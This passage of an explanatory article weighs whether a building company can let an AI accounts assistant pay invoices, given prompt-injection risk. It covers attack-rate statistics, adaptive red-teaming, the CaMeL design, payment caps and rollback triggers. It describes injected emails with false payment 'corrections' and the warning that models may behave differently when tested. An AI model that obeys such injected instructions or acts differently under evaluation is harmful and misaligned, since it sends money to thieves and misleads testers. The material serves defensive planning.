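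If this is roughly right, the average rate is a poor guide for any one company. The building company has one assistant with one set of instructions and tools. If that setup is among the vulnerable ones, at least one of the 200 malicious emails it gets each year will almost certainly work; otherwise none will. The company can't learn from the published average whether its setup is vulnerable, so it would have to test it.

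The uncertainty is just as large for Opus 5. If attempts are independent, a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts means about 0.13% per attempt, and 200 emails would have about a 24% chance of at least one success. If instead 2% of arrangements are vulnerable and the rest are immune, the chance stays at 2% no matter how many emails arrive.

At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 3.77%, seven or eight of the 200 emails would succeed as attacks each year. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that every criminal who writes to a building company is as good at prompt injection as OpenAI's testers. TechRepublic notes that the percentages measure attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in ordinary use.

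### What it takes to show that a rate is low

A company might decide to lift a restriction once the attack success rate is below 1 in 1,000. To show this with 95% confidence, a tester needs 2,995 attempts without a success. That is the smallest number at which a system with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would have at most a 5% chance of stopping every attack (0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05). If one attack succeeds, the tester needs about 4,740 attempts in total.

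When a test records no successful attacks, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a rough upper limit on the true attack rate. If each scenario counts as one trial, zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. At that rate, the accounts assistant would be no safer than the building company's original one, which had a 1% rate.

Running 3,000 automated attempts is feasible, since at a minute each they take about two days. It is harder to make the attempts different from each other and at least as good as the real attacks. A tester who sends 3,000 rewordings of one weak attack learns very little about other kinds of attack.

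In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that most of the published defences they examined failed against attackers who adapted to each one. Such tests are still uncommon for browser agents, and *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026) calls them "limited in scope". One earlier defence had been hardened only against adaptive attacks in text, and another was tested with a single fixed instruction aimed at the guard.

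The benchmark's own attacks are closer to what a determined criminal would do. The attacker refines the attack separately for each defence, using the defence's explanations or the agent's responses as feedback. If a defence raises alarms, the attack counts as a success only if the harmful action comes before the first alarm. This rule suits payments, because an alarm raised after the money has gone is too late to stop the transfer.

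The benchmark also includes attackers who can't query the target and must reuse pages they prepared against another agent. A fraudster who practises on their own copy of a model before writing to 1,000 companies would be in much the same position.

Developers can test their own products more thoroughly than most outsiders can. OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent in Atlas. The attacking model proposes an injection, a simulator predicts how the agent will react, and the attacking model uses the agent's full reasoning, which outsiders can't see, to improve the next version. OpenAI says the system found strategies that its human red-teamers had missed, including attacks that unfold over tens or hundreds of steps.

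But a developer also decides which results to publish, and it has a product to sell. The most convincing test would come from outsiders who have the same access to the model as the developer and are free to publish whatever they find.

The Five Eyes agencies warn that a model can behave differently when someone is testing it, so even a good test can mislead. In September, OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), writing that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI was discussing tests of whether the model behaves as intended when nobody attacks it, but the caution applies at least as much to tests against an attacker.

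### Designs that guarantee an action

A company can also get around the problem of measuring the model by arranging things so that untrusted content cannot trigger a particular action, even if the model believes every word of it. The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which researchers from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025. If the building company used it, the accounts assistant would work like this:

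1. The clerk asks the assistant to pay today's invoices from approved suppliers.
2. A first language model, which sees the clerk's request but no emails, writes a short program. The program fetches the emails, gets an invoice number and an amount from each, finds the matching order and pays the supplier.
3. A second language model reads the emails and fills in the invoice numbers and amounts. It has no tools, so it can't do anything else.
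4. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from.
5. Before each payment, the software checks a fixed policy. For example, the account number must come from the company's supplier register and never from an email.

Even if the second model accepts the false "correction" in the timber yard's email, the thief will not be paid the £380. The program was finished before either model processed the email, and it has no step for paying shortfalls. If the second model returned the thief's account number, the policy would reject it.

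Agents complete fewer tasks with this protection. On AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for testing agents, CaMeL completed 77%, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. An earlier version of CaMeL had completed 67%. The drop is largest on tasks where the agent has to read something before it can know what to do next, such as "do what the architect asks in this email".

CaMeL also doesn't stop the second model from returning a false amount or writing a false summary, which the clerk may act on. Somebody has to write the policies, and if they are too strict, the clerk will get so many approval requests that they stop reading them. An attacker may also be able to infer private information from the program's visible behavior, such as how many times it fetches a page.

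Later work has tried to extend the idea to agents that operate a screen, where planning ahead is harder. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a model writes the whole plan, including every branch, before it sees anything an attacker could have altered. This keeps new instructions out, but misleading buttons on a page can still lead the agent to take the wrong branch of its own plan. The protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of the leading unprotected ones, a much larger loss than CaMeL's.

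Microsoft's FIDES similarly tracks the origin of data. PYMNTS lists it as one of several protections at the company, along with hardened instructions and filters, so Microsoft evidently doesn't rely on FIDES alone.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the general approach. Its researchers built an attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds, and used it to try to make models reveal secrets in more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The only defence that held used ordinary software to check each response before the user saw it, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

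The shortcut for clean records puts the leak rate below about 1 in 5,000 for attacks like those in the test. The software's job was easy because it could know which secrets to look for. Comparing an account number with a list is similarly easy, but no such check exists for whether an email is misleading.

### Five criteria and the accounts assistant

Suppose the building company has restricted its accounts assistant to drafting payments, and the owner wants it to pay invoices again. This would save the clerk an extra hour a week, worth about £1,000 a year. None of the agencies offers a complete test for this decision, but their advice and the research on defences suggest five criteria.

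| Criterion | Who proposes it | What the building company could do |
|---|---|---|
| A guarantee for the specific action | David C, who wants fixed rules around a model's actions, and CaMeL's designers | Have software pay only accounts in a register that the clerk has checked by phone |
| Independent adaptive testing | Nasr and colleagues for adaptive attackers, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners for third-party reviews | Pay an outside tester to try to get money to an account outside the register |
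| A cap on loss | Follows from David C's rule of assessing the worst case | Have the bank limit the assistant to £500 a payment and £1,000 a month |
| Reversibility | The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, and the Canadian government's guide | Hold each payment for one working day so the clerk can cancel it |
| A trigger for restoring the restriction | The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners | Remove the payment tool after any false payment or any change of model |

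The guarantee does the most to protect the company. With the register in place, a thief has to fool the clerk on the phone or change the register, so the assistant must have no way to edit it. An email could still make the assistant pay the timber yard early or twice, but an honest supplier will return the money. The clerk still has to handle new suppliers, because they have no checked account to pay, so the company lifts the restriction for most payments but keeps it for the ones thieves care about most.

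A tester should therefore spend less time measuring how often false emails fool the model and more time looking for ways around the register. For example, the assistant may have a tool for updating suppliers' contact details that can also change their bank details. The company can fix a flaw like that permanently, but it can't do the same for a model's tendency to be fooled by what it reads.

The cap protects the company if the guarantee has a flaw that nobody found. At £1,000 a month, the worst month would cost about as much as the payment tool saves in a year, which would be annoying but survivable. The £4,200 timber invoice would be over the limit, so the clerk would still approve it, and the assistant would save somewhat less than the full hour.

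A bank transfer is hard to reverse, so the delay has to come before the payment. The delay works only if the clerk looks at the list. It should last a working day rather than 24 hours, because a thief could write on a Friday evening and the 24 hours would run out over the weekend.

The trigger makes the cap more effective, because a monthly limit alone would allow a thief to take £12,000 in a year. The Five Eyes agencies recommend reducing an agent's autonomy after failures and automatically restricting its permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Removing permissions automatically is better than leaving the decision to someone who has got used to the extra hour. An attacker might set off the trigger on purpose, but the company would lose only a little of the clerk's time while it investigated.

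The company should write the trigger down before it restores the payment tool. Otherwise it will be tempted to explain away the first false payment as a special case. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a blog review of a recent Anthropic system card, thezvi makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, asking what test results would have changed Anthropic's mind and where the threshold will be next time.

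A change of model should count as a trigger because test results go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November, less than seven weeks after the system card for Opus 5.5. The model that answers may also differ from the one in the product's name. According to thezvi, Fable 5.2 falls back to Opus 4.8 when its cybersecurity safeguards require it, and Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 5 in Gray Swan's test. A company that relies on a published rate should ask its vendor which models the rate covers.

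Not every permission has to meet all five criteria. Permission to sort invoices into folders needs to meet only the reversibility criterion, since anyone can move an invoice back. A test result alone shouldn't be enough to justify a permission that could ruin the company. With the register and the cap, the company could survive even if every malicious email fooled the model.

The clerk's AI browser is harder to approve, even though browser agents have the best published result, Opus 5's attack rate of zero. The browser clicks on the bank's web page using the clerk's login, and the building company's software can't easily distinguish a click that pays someone from one that opens a statement. OpenAI designed its agent to ask for confirmation before purchases and emails, but this works only if the product recognises the action and the clerk reads the request. Only the bank can enforce a register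 of payees or a monthly cap on its site. Unless it does, the company should keep the agent off that site, though it could still let the agent compare tile prices while logged out.
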